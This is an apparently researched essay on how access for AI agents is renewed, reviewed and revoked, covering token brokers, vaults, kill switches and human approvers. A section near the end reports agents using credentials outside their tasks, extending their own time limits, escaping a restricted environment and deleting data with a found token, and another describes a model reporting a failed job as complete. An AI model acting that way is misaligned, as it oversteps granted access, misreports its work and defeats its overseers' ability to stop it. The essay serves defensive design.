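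Approvers often lack the information they need to refuse a renewal. Pooya Jaferian and colleagues interviewed IT professionals for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) and found that a reviewer needs to know about the person, the job, the access rights and their history. A typical review shows a name and the title of a permission. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a note from LERSSE, the laboratory where he worked, describes an interface that supplies this background. In most of the scenarios tested, reviewers worked more efficiently with it than with two kinds of interface then in use. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who doesn't understand a permission tends to keep it.

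An AI agent's request can hide what matters even from an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files or could have done so. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some reports counted under both. One prompt was a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script, and approving it let through whatever the script contained. These reports cannot be used to measure how often approval works, because people rarely publish requests that they read and refused.

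Zhong and colleagues propose that a file system hold back an agent's changes until the user has seen them. A renewal allows this kind of review without a special file system, because the agent already has a month of activity to look at. The office manager could see how many messages the agent read, which folders it moved them to, and how many of its drafts anyone sent. If nobody sent any of its drafts in April, she might ask why the agent was still running. But most consent pages list only what the program would be allowed to do.

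The office manager is also more likely to be blamed for wrongly refusing than for wrongly approving. If she refuses and the company still needed the agent, customers' emails go unanswered by Monday and everybody knows who stopped it. Approving an agent that should have gone probably has no visible effect, and if it leaks mail a year later, she shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it before her. Baumer and colleagues describe this imbalance in real reviews, and add that removing rights goes against the interests of an actual colleague. The participants in their experiment faced none of these pressures and still leaned towards keeping rights, so blame is not the only cause, but it may help explain why real reviewers removed so much less than the students did.

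Reviewers can get around a requirement to justify their approvals. One of the specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had required reviewers to write a note on each right. One reviewer typed question marks into every field, and the software accepted this.

Most of these causes affect the person who has to refuse a renewal, so they matter less where access ends unless someone asks for it, as at Instacart and in open banking. Access there ended because it lapsed, and an approver's refusal rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

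### Emergencies that renew every year

United States emergency law is a large test of yearly renewal outside computing. A president who declares a national emergency gains special powers, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. By the 1970s, four declarations were still in force, the oldest from 1933, because nobody had ended them. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent this. An emergency now ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

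US presidents have renewed most national emergencies as a matter of routine, even though an emergency ends unless the president acts to renew it and Congress is supposed to check. More than 40 were in force by 2025. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden continued the emergency each year. For decades, presidents gave almost the same reason in their notices, that relations with Iran had not returned to normal.

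Human approvers do sometimes refuse renewals. Barack Obama ended the emergency over Burma in 2016, after the country's elections. For more than 40 years, neither chamber of Congress voted on whether to end an emergency, despite the instruction to consider doing so every six months. Both voted in 2019 to end the one that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him. In 2023 Congress passed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, and Biden signed it a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

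Renewal is not always a sign of inattention. Many US sanctions legally require a declared emergency, so letting the Iran declaration lapse would have removed the basis for a policy that presidents of both parties wanted. Officials may have considered the sanctions carefully each year and treated the renewal notice as paperwork. Treating it that way still defeats the purpose of the anniversary, which was to make someone ask whether there was an emergency.

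The case also shows how much depends on who decides. The president holds the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, much as an agent's supplier would if it could approve its own access. Under the Act, an emergency ends unless the president renews it, but once it is renewed, it continues unless Congress acts. Congress is independent and has a reason to refuse, but it mostly stayed silent.

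### How to find out

Companies have some easy ways to check whether their approvers refuse bad renewals, but none is good enough. The removal rate is ambiguous, as Schira explains. Very fast reviews are suspicious, but some people are both quick and right. Baumer and colleagues suggest asking reviewers how well they did, since the students' own ratings matched their accuracy fairly closely. But the students had a description to check themselves against, and Yan's participants felt in control whether or not they were stopping the assistant.

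A company could settle whether approvers refuse bad grants by planting some among its ordinary renewals. Anthropic did something similar with commands, in a study set up for the purpose.

1. A team that takes no part in the reviews creates test grants that somebody should refuse. One might belong to a contractor whose project has closed, or to an agent that sorts a mailbox nobody reads. Each leads only to an empty system, so that a wrong yes does no harm.
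2. The team mixes them into the normal review, or sends them as normal renewal requests, with the usual descriptions and a believable history.
3. The software records whether each approver keeps the grant, removes it or does not answer, because refusal and lapse need separate counts.
4. The team deletes every test grant when the review closes.
5. For a random sample of the real rights that reviewers kept, the team asks the holders and their colleagues whether anyone still needs them. This gives the true share of bad rights, which the ten specialists could only guess.
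6. The team also counts how many removed rights people ask to have back, as an estimate of wrong refusals.

If approvers caught about 14% of the test grants, as Anthropic's testers did with commands, 200 test grants would be enough to measure the rate to within about five percentage points, provided they went to many reviewers. In a review of 100,000 rights, those 200 would make up 0.2% of the list, too few to change what reviewers expect.

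The company could use the same method to compare review designs. It could randomly give some approvers the usual list, some a summary of what the holder did since the last renewal, and some a list with every grant already marked "remove". Baumer and colleagues found that this default did not improve accuracy when half the rights were bad, but it might when bad rights are rare and reviewers mostly accept what they see. The experiment would also test whether people refuse an agent's renewal more or less often than a colleague's, which none of these studies can show.

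Companies would have to decide whether to tell approvers about the test grants. Keeping the tests secret gives a more accurate measure of how approvers normally behave, but telling them gives them a reason to read the requests. They would expect some bad grants and know that someone would notice a wrong approval within weeks.

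## Can an AI agent renew its own access?

If a mail agent can get its next token without the office manager, her careful review of renewal requests stops nothing. Access that lapses unless someone renews it also ends only if the agent can't renew it, because a program on a timer won't miss a renewal. A fixed end date fails in the same way if the agent can start a new grant when the old one runs out. Refusal is more reliable, because an issuer outside the agent's control can decline a request however often the agent sends it, but this works only while the agent has no other source of access.

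*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep memory and access between sessions, found that researchers usually treat an agent's credentials as settings. It found almost no work on expiring tokens once the authority behind them has lapsed.

### Where the power to renew sits

Agents today can reach the means of renewal in four main ways, and some can reach several at once.

| Where the power to renew sits | What the agent could do | What a refusal still stops |
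|---|---|---|
| A refresh token in a file the agent can read | Exchange the token itself, or copy it to another program or machine | Every copy, if the issuer cancels the grant |
| A refresh loop in the software that runs the agent | Cause a renewal by making a call, without seeing the token | The next renewal at that service |
| A cloud identity open to any process on the machine | Ask for a new token at any time, or start another program that asks | All use of that identity, including by harmless programs |
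| Permission to create credentials | Make a new credential with a later end date | Only the credential that the issuer refuses to renew |

Refresh tokens and keys end up in readable files because a coding agent often runs on a developer's computer, with the developer's rights. It can then use the developer's cloud login, code-hosting token and software-publishing token. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in start-up scripts, in settings files readable by every user of the machine, and in the agents' working folders.

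Many of these credentials never need renewing. Agents often connect to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a count of 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them still valid. If a fixed key has no end date, the issuer has no regular occasion to refuse the agent further access.

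A stored refresh token can also outlive the account of the person who supplied it. SecureAuth, which sells sign-in software, describes a company that closes an employee's main account when she leaves. The agent software on her laptop still holds its own tokens and sends them directly to an outside service, such as a code-hosting site, which does not check with the company's sign-in system. The service keeps issuing tokens until it receives notice that the grant has ended, so closing her main account does not by itself end the agent's access.

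With a refresh loop, the agent doesn't need to know that tokens exist. Scalekit's *Managing OAuth Token Refresh for Long-Running Agents*, a guide from a company that sells a token store, describes the usual arrangement. When the agent calls a tool, a few lines of code around that tool check the token's age and refresh it if necessary. A six-hour overnight run against HubSpot, Google Workspace and Salesforce would need between 21 and 42 renewals, depending on how the customer has set up Salesforce.

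Some tokens renew without the loop. Okta's *API token management*, an older help page, describes tokens that last 30 days and renew automatically whenever a program uses them. A token stops working only after 30 days without use or when its creator's account is closed. To avoid interruptions, the page recommends creating tokens from a service account that nobody will close. A forgotten program that keeps using such a token then keeps its access after the person who set it up leaves, until someone thinks to revoke it.

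An agent may also mishandle a refusal. Scalekit describes a tool whose code turned every error into an empty result. When the token expired, the language model treated the empty result as a sign that no customers matched its search, carried on and reported the job as complete. In another failure, the model receives a "401 Unauthorized" error and chooses a plausible next step that avoids the failed tool. That may be harmless, but it means an agent may respond to a refusal by trying whatever else it can reach.

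Cloud providers let a company attach an identity to a rented machine. A program on that machine can request an access token from a local address without presenting any secret, so an agent that can run commands there can do the same. An administrator can block the agent by removing the identity's rights, but this also cuts off every other program that shares the identity. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Identity authentication issues*, a default policy for agents on its platform ties tokens to the environment in which the agent runs, and a developer who needs to share tokens can switch it off with one setting. The policy should stop a copied token from working elsewhere, but the agent can still request its next token from inside that environment.

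Permission to create credentials is the most serious of the four, because it can let an agent keep its access after someone refuses to renew it, as well as after it expires. Suppose the office manager gives the mail agent an administrator's role so that it can set up mail connections, and the role includes creating keys. Before its 30-day grant ends, the agent could create a key that lasts a year. Zhu and Wang, in their work on long-running agents, point out that a token may have created another token, so cancelling the first closes only one path to access. Their protocol treats the cancellation as evidence about that path, and treats the shutdown as unfinished until it has accounted for the others.

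*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a 2026 proposal, describes two remedies. One is to make tokens expire after about five minutes. The other is to have each token identify the token it came from, so that the service can trace the chain back and reject the request if any token in the chain no longer exists. Tracing the chain would catch a token that the agent made for itself, provided the agent couldn't leave out the link to the earlier token. Both remedies slow the agent down.

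### One call through a broker

A broker is a program that holds the credentials and makes calls on the agent's behalf. Vendors call it a token vault when its main job is storing and refreshing tokens. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) explain in *CapSeal* that an agent with a key in its own memory or files can reveal it, for instance to an attacker whose instructions it follows. Their broker lets the agent request particular web calls and remote commands without ever receiving the key. They have built a prototype and set out a plan for attacking it.

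Suppose the company puts a broker beside the mail agent. The steps below combine the design in *Caging the Agents* with the refresh that a token vault performs.

1. The agent wants a list of new messages. It sends the request, with no token, to the broker's address on its own machine.
2. The broker compares the request with its rules. The mail server must be on the list of permitted destinations, the agent must be within its rate limit, and the request must not be too large.
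3. The broker looks up the stored access token. If the token has expired, the broker exchanges the refresh token at the issuer and stores what comes back.
4. The broker adds the access token to the request and forwards it to the mail server.
5. The mail server checks the token and returns the messages, which the broker passes to the agent without the token.

The email with hidden instructions can still make the agent misuse its access, because the broker will carry out any request that fits the rules. But the attacker can't steal the token and use it elsewhere, and the company can end the agent's access at step 2, so the next call fails. An agent that held a 15-minute token could keep using it until it expired.

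None of the five steps checks whether the company still wants its mail read. The broker could even refresh on every request, so that the mail server never received a token more than a moment old. The secret would be very well protected, but the forgotten agent would keep reading the mail, just as it does with a refresh token in a file.

With automatic renewal, a crashed holder's access normally still expires, but a token vault may remove that protection. Scalekit's vault refreshes each token before it expires, on a schedule that starts when the token is issued. If a vault does this even when no agent is calling, the grant remains valid after the agent has permanently crashed.

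Some vaults keep the refresh token out of the agent's reach but still let the agent renew its access. Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker* announces a service for agents that work while no user is signed in, which Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026) dates to 30 July. The agent signs its request with a private key or certificate and names the user, the connection it wants and its business purpose. Auth0 checks the signature, checks that nobody has sent the same request before, and returns a short-lived access token. Each agent can reach at most five connections and 20 permissions, and the company can restrict it to known network addresses. These are good limits on what a thief could do with the key. But Auth0 logs the purpose without describing any check of whether it is true or still current, so an agent that holds its key can get a new token whenever it requests one.

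Endor Labs, which sells tools for checking software, uses a smaller version. A program on the developer's computer exchanges her credentials for a short-lived, read-only token, which the agent uses. The agent never sees the credentials unless it has another way to open the file that contains them, but it gets a new token each time it runs the program.

A broker decides whether an agent gets access when it can withhold the credential. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the broker fills in the real one only after authorizing that particular call. According to Okta (2026), its Agent Gateway similarly checks the agent's identity, the user behind it and the company's policy at each tool call, then supplies a short-lived credential. Okta still offered the gateway only as a research release in July 2026. Either broker would refuse the forgotten mail agent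 if somebody had written a rule about March into the broker's policy.

The agent can also go round a broker. *aiAuthZ* governs only the tools that the company routes through it, and a coding agent usually has its own built-in way to run commands and open web pages. The paper gives three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A program scans the agent's settings and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the broker's.
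- The company puts the agent on a closed network whose only way out is the broker.
- The broker keeps all the secrets, so that a tool that escapes it finds nothing to use.

Storing everyone's tokens in one place creates a new risk. Auth0 warns that a developer's home-made database of refresh tokens is an extremely high-value target, and the same is true of a vendor's vault, however well the vendor guards it. In 2025, intruders took the tokens that Salesloft's chatbot held for hundreds of companies.

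### Keys in hardware and mandates from a person

*Agent Authenticator* tries to keep the power to renew access out of reach of both the agent and an ordinary intruder. It is based on the passkey, a key that stays on a person's phone or laptop and signs her in after she unlocks the device. Agents can't use passkeys because somebody has to touch the device each time, so the design gives the agent its own key for each service, held in secure hardware and controlled by a small separate program. The agent can ask that program for a signature but can't copy the key.

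The mandate limits which services the agent can use and what it can do, and it sets an end date. It can also list actions that need a person's approval each time. The office manager signs it with her own passkey. Until the end date, the mail agent can sign in any number of times with nobody present. After that, the program won't sign and the service won't accept a signature. The agent can't write itself a new mandate because the office manager's passkey is on her phone, so its access lapses even if everybody forgets about the agent.

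For an action on the approval list, such as sending a reply to a customer, the program sends a summary to her phone. Her approval covers that one message, and neither the agent nor a thief can reuse it for another. The program also records every request it signs or refuses in a log that nobody can shorten without leaving a gap.

The paper acknowledges that its design has weak points and that nobody has built the whole system yet. Hardware prevents copying, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature, so the program has to check whether it launched the process itself. A person or agent with administrator rights on the machine could defeat that check. The design also assumes that people read what they approve. The paper warns of approval fatigue and calls for user studies, and the track record of human approvers justifies both.

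### Separating use from issue

The mandate applies the rule that whoever uses a credential should not be able to issue one, which a company can follow without special hardware. For the mail agent, this means that the agent may ask the broker to read mail, the broker may exchange the refresh token, and only the office manager may create or extend the grant. Removing key creation from the agent's role does not affect its daily work, since sorting mail never requires a new key.

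*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several designs of this kind. In one, a user approves a precise description of an operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks that the request matches the description and carries out the operation itself. Another design tracks which grants an agent depends on and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent grant remains. That is sensible for a shared tool, but if five departments had each authorized the mail agent, it would lose access only after the last of the five grants ended.

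Agents that can change or copy themselves need stricter rules. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each successor inherits the full grant, the pair can spend 200, even though each passes every check. Restoring an old version causes a similar problem, because it may return with its old identity and regain authority that had ended. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, copies only divide what the original had left, a restored version counts as a newcomer, and new authority can come only from a source outside the agent's own lineage. Their prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases on both test set-ups. The guarantee holds only where every protected action passes through the system that enforces the rules.

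*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls time limits ill-suited to fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations as well. Suppose the mail agent gets 6,000 operations, enough to open 200 messages a day for 30 days. If it starts making one call a second, it uses up the allowance in 100 minutes. Each call brings the end of access closer, instead of postponing it as under sliding expiry. An idle agent would keep its allowance forever, so the company also needs to set an end date. Both limits fail if the agent can renew its own access.

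### Stopping an agent in Okta

Okta sells a service with which companies register their AI agents and control what they can reach. Its stop procedure shows how much of a real shutdown consists of refusing to issue the next token. Okta's support page on the "kill switch", as it stood in June 2026, gives three steps:

1. An administrator disables the agent's record.
2. The administrator disables the application linked to the agent.
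3. The administrator disables the authorization server, which is the part of Okta that issues the agent's tokens.

After the third step, the agent can't get new tokens. Tokens it already has keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Any other program that relied on the same authorization server couldn't get new tokens either.

Nothing starts this procedure automatically. The support page advises companies that want a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. If an alert about the mail agent arrives at two on Saturday morning and the administrator reads it at nine on Monday, the agent will have had 55 more hours of access.

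Okta's marketing has claimed more than its support page. In March 2026 Okta announced that it could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens, and its *Give every AI agent an identity* describes the kill switch as programmatic. Okta's April datasheet, which describes an instant switch that prevents new token requests, is closer to the support page. Part of the difference may be whether a person or software triggers the switch. Okta's developer documentation lists deactivation among the commands that other software can send, so a company could write a monitor that disables the agent's record without waiting for a person. SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reports on a broader kill switch that Okta presented at its September conference. It was still planned at that point, and would also revoke active tokens and end sessions.

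According to Okta's help pages, deactivating an agent doesn't affect its ownership, its credentials or its users' sign-on settings. Someone who reactivated the agent would presumably find its old key still in place.

The procedure covers only the tokens that Okta issues, so it wouldn't stop the agent software that SecureAuth describes, which refreshes directly with an outside service, or an agent with a fixed key in a file. Because it works by refusal, it also does nothing about an agent that everybody has forgotten. Okta offers periodic reviews to catch forgotten agents because, it says, companies rarely revoke permissions when a project ends.

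### Agents that took access nobody gave them

Developers and security companies have published cases in which agents used credentials outside their tasks or loosened limits on themselves. Such cases make it more important which credentials an agent can reach.

- Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reported in 2024 that its automated research program had tried to lengthen a time limit on its own experiments.
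- OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, also from 2024, describes a model that completed a broken security test by using access the testers had left open by mistake. A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes the model using an access token that belonged to someone else instead of asking its user to sign in.
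- The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, describes an agent that found a token in a file unrelated to its task and deleted a company's live data with it.
- Aembit, which sells access controls for software, recounts how OpenAI models in a 2026 test of hacking skills left their restricted environment and obtained credentials inside Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

These cases show that capable agents sometimes do this without an attacker's help, but not how often. Somebody noticed and wrote up each case, usually without a count of the sessions in which nothing happened, and developers look for such behaviour harder in testing than most companies do in daily use. None of the cases quite shows an agent renewing an expired permission. Sakana's comes closest, and the others concern agents that used access from another source. They still weaken the case for relying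 on expiry, since an agent that finds another credential has no need to renew its own.

Outsiders cause much of the known damage. *Agent Authenticator* analyses five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which attackers either steered agents with planted text or used malicious software to steal developers' credentials. In one incident, the software stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 computers, using AI tools it found on those computers to help search for the credentials.

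The Identity Defined Security Alliance argues that the incident it describes could not have happened if the token had been narrow, short-lived or subject to a person's approval. The agent had found a token in a file. The token was made for managing web addresses, but it could also delete data because the platform offered no narrower kind. A narrow token would have prevented the deletion. A short expiry time would have helped only if the file held an expired access token and not a refresh token that could produce a new one.

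### Agents with no user to ask

Vendors who sell unattended renewal make a serious case for it. Auth0's examples are an agent that searches a user's inbox for tax receipts and one that processes invoices overnight. Nobody is signed in while they run, so requiring a person to renew access will stop the work. Auth0 adds that developers used to handle this by storing long-lived refresh tokens in their own databases. A rule against unattended renewal might lead them to do that again, or to use fixed keys, which half of the MCP servers in the analysis already used.

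Interruption does harm too, and sometimes nobody notices it. In Scalekit's example, a customer discovered after three weeks that part of an overnight report was missing, although the log recorded every run as a success. Scalekit also describes a customer's employee who connects an agent to Salesforce and leaves the company two quarters later. The company revokes her access when she leaves, and the agent stops. Scalekit counts this as damage, which it is for a customer who still wants the reports. But the check has also worked as intended, because the person who gave permission has left and nobody has replaced her consent. Scalekit's remedy still requires consent. Its software pauses the affected task, sends the customer a link to reconnect, and resumes from the last saved point once somebody has agreed.

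Even when renewal must happen unattended, the agent need not control it. A broker can renew access at three in the morning under a mandate that a person signed last week, and refuse after the mandate's end date, both without anyone present. The main drawback is that somebody has to be available to sign again on that date, but an agent that can pause and resume will lose little work.

An agent that runs unattended can still have someone to ask for renewal. An overnight invoice agent has no user at the keyboard, but some department runs it, pays for it and would notice if the invoices stopped. Okta won't let an administrator activate a registered agent until it has at least one owner, so someone can receive a renewal request. That owner may leave, or may approve requests without reading them. An agent has no one to ask only when its owner has left and nobody would miss its work, and in that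 case letting its access lapse harms nobody.

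## How renewal designs compare on silence, freshness and independence

A renewal request can go unanswered because nobody wants the access any more, or because the person who should answer is on holiday. The issuer can't tell these cases apart, so whoever sets up the system has to decide in advance whether silence continues the access or ends it.

### What happens when nobody answers

In Entra's access reviews, the company makes this choice for each review. Microsoft offers four settings for people whom no reviewer has judged by the deadline:

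- "No change" leaves their access as it was.
- "Approve access" approves it.
- "Remove access" ends it.
- "Take recommendations" follows Entra's own advice, which can depend on whether the person has signed in during the past 30 days.

Microsoft warns that everyone could lose access to a resource if reviewers don't respond and the organization has set Entra to apply "Remove access" or "Take recommendations" automatically. It gives no such warning about "No change", although that setting would leave every unwanted right in place if reviewers didn't respond.

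Companies can also create reviews through their own software. For these, Microsoft's *accessReviewScheduleSettings resource type* gives defaults that favour continued access. Entra sends no emails and makes no decision when reviewers don't respond. It also doesn't apply the decisions reviewers do make until an administrator tells it to, so a person whose access is refused keeps it until then. Microsoft's sample code for reviewing groups instead treats three days without a response as a denial, which Entra applies automatically. People under review could therefore lose access while a group owner is away for a long weekend.

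A reviewer can also answer "Don't know". According to Microsoft, the user then keeps the access and Entra logs the choice. Under the "Remove access" setting, access therefore ends if the reviewer ignores the email but continues if she answers "Don't know".

A renewal check can also go unanswered because a system is down. When Entra's main sign-in service fails, a backup service keeps issuing access tokens for existing sessions. Microsoft says these repeat authentications make up more than 90% of those Entra handles. The backup can't look up a user's current groups, roles or risk rating. Under the resilience defaults, which are on for every policy unless an administrator disables them, it uses data collected at the start of the session. If they are disabled, it blocks anyone whose status it can't check, including people the policy was never meant to cover.

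Explicit revocations still work during an outage, because the backup receives the same revocation events as continuous access evaluation. Other changes don't reach it. If an administrator gave someone a role an hour before the failure, and that role requires a stronger sign-in, the backup would treat her as though she didn't have the role. Microsoft says the backup extends sessions even where a policy demands a new sign-in every hour, but its documentation of the backup system lists such policies as unsupported. Companies can't test which is true, because Microsoft offers no dry run. Any extension is limited, though, because the backup stores tokens and sessions for up to three days, according to Virtualization Review (2026).

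If nobody uses an app for a few months, Android resets the permissions the app obtained through prompts, without asking anyone (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). This is the default for apps built for Android 11 or later. When the owner next opens the app, she has to grant the permissions again. A wrong reset is easy for her to fix, because she is holding the phone when the app asks.

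The Register (2021) asked Google whether it had left "a few months" vague so that nobody could game the system, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had. Developers can still read the exact threshold on their own Android 12 devices with one command.

Android's weak point is what it accepts as use. According to Google's *App hibernation*, an app counts as used if another app on the phone calls one of its components, even if the owner does nothing. An app that other software keeps calling will keep its permissions after its owner has forgotten it, just as the mail agent does by refreshing on a timer. Android also exempts apps in a work profile and apps with no launcher icon. An app that works in the background, such as one that reports where family members are, can ask its owner to turn the reset off. These exemptions cover most of the apps that resemble the mail agent.

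### How long an unwanted grant lasts

The calculation below compares these choices using assumed inputs. Reviews take place once a year, and a grant becomes unwanted just after one. Reviewers who answer refuse 5% of unwanted grants, which is the most that real access reviews seem to have caught if the specialists' estimate is right. They never refuse a grant that is still wanted. Where the table includes silence, 30% of reviewers don't answer, whether the grant is wanted or not.

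If each review ends an unwanted grant with probability *p*, regardless of what earlier reviewers did, the grant lasts 1/*p* years on average. When silence ends access,

*p* = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335

and the average is about three years.

| Assumed design | Chance that a review ends an unwanted grant | Average time it lasts | Unwanted grants left after 10 years | Wanted grants lost each year |
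|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding expiry, nobody asked | No review | No end | 100% | None |
| Yearly review, everyone answers | 5% | 20 years | 60% | None |
| Yearly review, 30% silent, silence continues access | 3.5% | 29 years | 70% | None |
| Yearly review, 30% silent, silence ends access | 33.5% | 3 years | 2% | 30% |

Ending access on silence removes far more grants than refusal does, but it removes them indiscriminately. Suppose the company has 1,000 grants and 50 of them are unwanted. In the first year, silence would end 15 unwanted grants and 285 wanted ones. On these assumptions, that is 30% of each group, about what the company would get by ending 30% of its grants at random. The wanted grants are separated from the unwanted ones afterwards, when holders who need their access ask for it back and the others don't.

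The company can do better if silence is evidence that a grant isn't needed, and a holder's silence is better evidence of that than a busy reviewer's. Suppose it asks the holders, and 80% of those with unwanted grants ignore the message, compared with 5% of those who still need theirs. An unwanted grant would then last 15 months on average, and the company would lose 5% of wanted grants a year. These percentages are also invented, but engineers at Instacart similarly didn't renew access they didn't need.

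Microsoft uses this order in an example of a staged review of people who have an exception to a company rule. The holders answer first, and those who don't respond lose the exception. Managers then review those who say they still need it, and the exception's owners review only those the managers approve, so the owners have a shorter list to judge.

The order doesn't suit an agent that renews its own access, because software on a timer always responds. The company would have to ask a person who would notice if the mail agent's drafts stopped coming.

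### Repeated checks of the same evidence

The 20-year average assumes that every review gives an unwanted grant a new 5% chance of removal, which may be too optimistic. Reviewers may refuse 5% of unwanted grants because only 5% look wrong on the list. The first review would then remove all of those, and later reviews would approve the other 95% every year. A company that knows its removal rate from only one review can't tell which case it is in.

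The same problem affects automatic checks. Suppose the mail agent is misbehaving and the check at each renewal has a 1% chance of catching it. If the 96 checks in a day are independent, meaning that a miss at one renewal makes a miss at the next no more likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>96</sup> ≈ 62%

If every renewal uses the same unchanged evidence, all 96 checks give the same result as the first, and the chance stays at 1%. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how often the evidence changes.

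| How often the evidence changes | Chance of catching the agent within a day | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| At every renewal | 62% | Almost 100% |
| Every hour | 21% | 99.9% |
| Every day | 1% | 26% |
| Never | 1% | 1% |

If the records change once a day, cutting the token's lifetime from 15 minutes to five would triple the number of checks without improving detection. It would only make a refusal take effect sooner.

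Checking fresh evidence at each renewal also creates more chances of a wrong refusal. At 96 renewals a day, a check that wrongly refuses a well-behaved agent once in 1,000 renewals would interrupt it on about 9% of days. With one wrong refusal in 100, the figure would be about 62%. An engineer who gets many complaints about these interruptions will probably make the check more lenient or run it on data that changes less often.

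Under Entra's resilience defaults, an agent whose session continued through a three-day outage could renew 288 times on the basis of one check at the start of the session. Human reviews also rely on old information. Microsoft records who has access when a review opens and leaves later changes for the next review, so a reviewer who answers on the last day of a 30-day review is judging a month-old list.

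Recent evidence can also be irrelevant. Entra's recommendation counts any sign-in during the past 30 days, including those a program makes with nobody present. If the company applied this test to the mail agent, which renews 96 times a day, Entra would recommend approval every time. It would recommend denying access to an employee on six weeks' leave.

### When the second checker already knows the answer

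Requiring two people to agree is a common remedy for careless approval. Hospitals have used it for decades when nurses give drugs to children, and researchers have measured how well it works.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Independent observers recorded each check as it happened. A check counted as independent if the second nurse reached her own answer, and as primed if the other nurse shared information that might influence her, such as a dose already calculated.

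| Second checks on the 3,563 doses that required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses did the required second check almost every time, but the second nurse had nearly always heard the answer before checking. Where the hospital required a second check, checking had no significant link to errors or their potential severity. This comparison is fairly weak, because only 231 doses lacked a full check. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

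Optional checks did better. The hospital let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check on another 1,577 doses, and they asked for one on 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something specific to look for. This explanation can't be confirmed from the study, because the nurses chose which doses to check.

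With only 36 independent checks, the study also can't show whether independence would have helped. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised trial in a simulated setting, reports that independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but didn't help nurses early in their careers. The independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The trial's conclusions also mention social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task, and the possibility that independent checking doesn't suit every situation.

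The wider evidence is no stronger. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checkers are better than one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list reasons second checks become superficial, including time pressure, interruptions and a junior nurse's reluctance to question a senior one. They add that studies often count a check as done if someone recorded it, whatever its quality.

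A manager who receives a renewal request marked "approved by the office manager" is in much the same position as the primed nurse. Entra hides earlier answers from later reviewers by default. In Microsoft's example of a staged review, this achieves little, because only people approved at one stage move on to the next. The manager therefore knows that everyone on her list has already been approved. To keep her judgement independent, the company would have to send everyone to the next stage, but then the staged review would no longer save work.

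Entra's single-stage reviews are worse in this respect. Several reviewers can judge the same person, and they can read one another's comments. The last decision applies, so a hurried approval overrides an earlier, careful refusal.

A second approver who judges independently helps, but only modestly when both approvers rarely refuse. Suppose two approvers each refuse 5% of unwanted grants at each yearly review, and either can end the access. If their judgements are unrelated, together they refuse 9.75%, and an unwanted grant lasts about ten years on average. If the second copies the first, the grant lasts 20 years on average, the same as with one approver.

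### An AI model as the approver

Companies have begun to let software advise on renewals and sometimes decide them. One simple rule, "Take recommendations", decides every case the reviewers leave unanswered. It can go by a person's last sign-in or, as Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* explains, recommend denial for people whose access differs from that of others in their part of the organisation.

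Microsoft went further with its Access Review Agent, an AI assistant that examines sign-ins, changes in a person's peer group and unusual patterns of access, then guides reviewers through their decisions in Microsoft Teams. Microsoft presented it as a remedy for reviewers who approve everything without reading. On 1 April 2026 Microsoft removed references to the agent from its governance documentation. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records the removal without a reason. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether reviewers who use the agent refuse more bad renewals.

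In the student experiment by Baumer and colleagues, the software's "keep" or "remove" marks were correct for half the rights, so the results give some idea of how far people follow advice. The researchers later regrouped the decisions by whether the mark had been correct. On that basis, participants would have removed about 64 of the 80 bad rights with only correct marks and about 59 with only wrong marks.

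The advice therefore made little difference, whether it was good or bad. But the participants had a description of each team's work to check the marks against, and marks that never varied can't have looked much like advice. An AI model that gives a plausible reason for each recommendation might have more influence, especially on a reviewer who doesn't understand the permission. The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed worried that such a reviewer would adopt the default without thinking.

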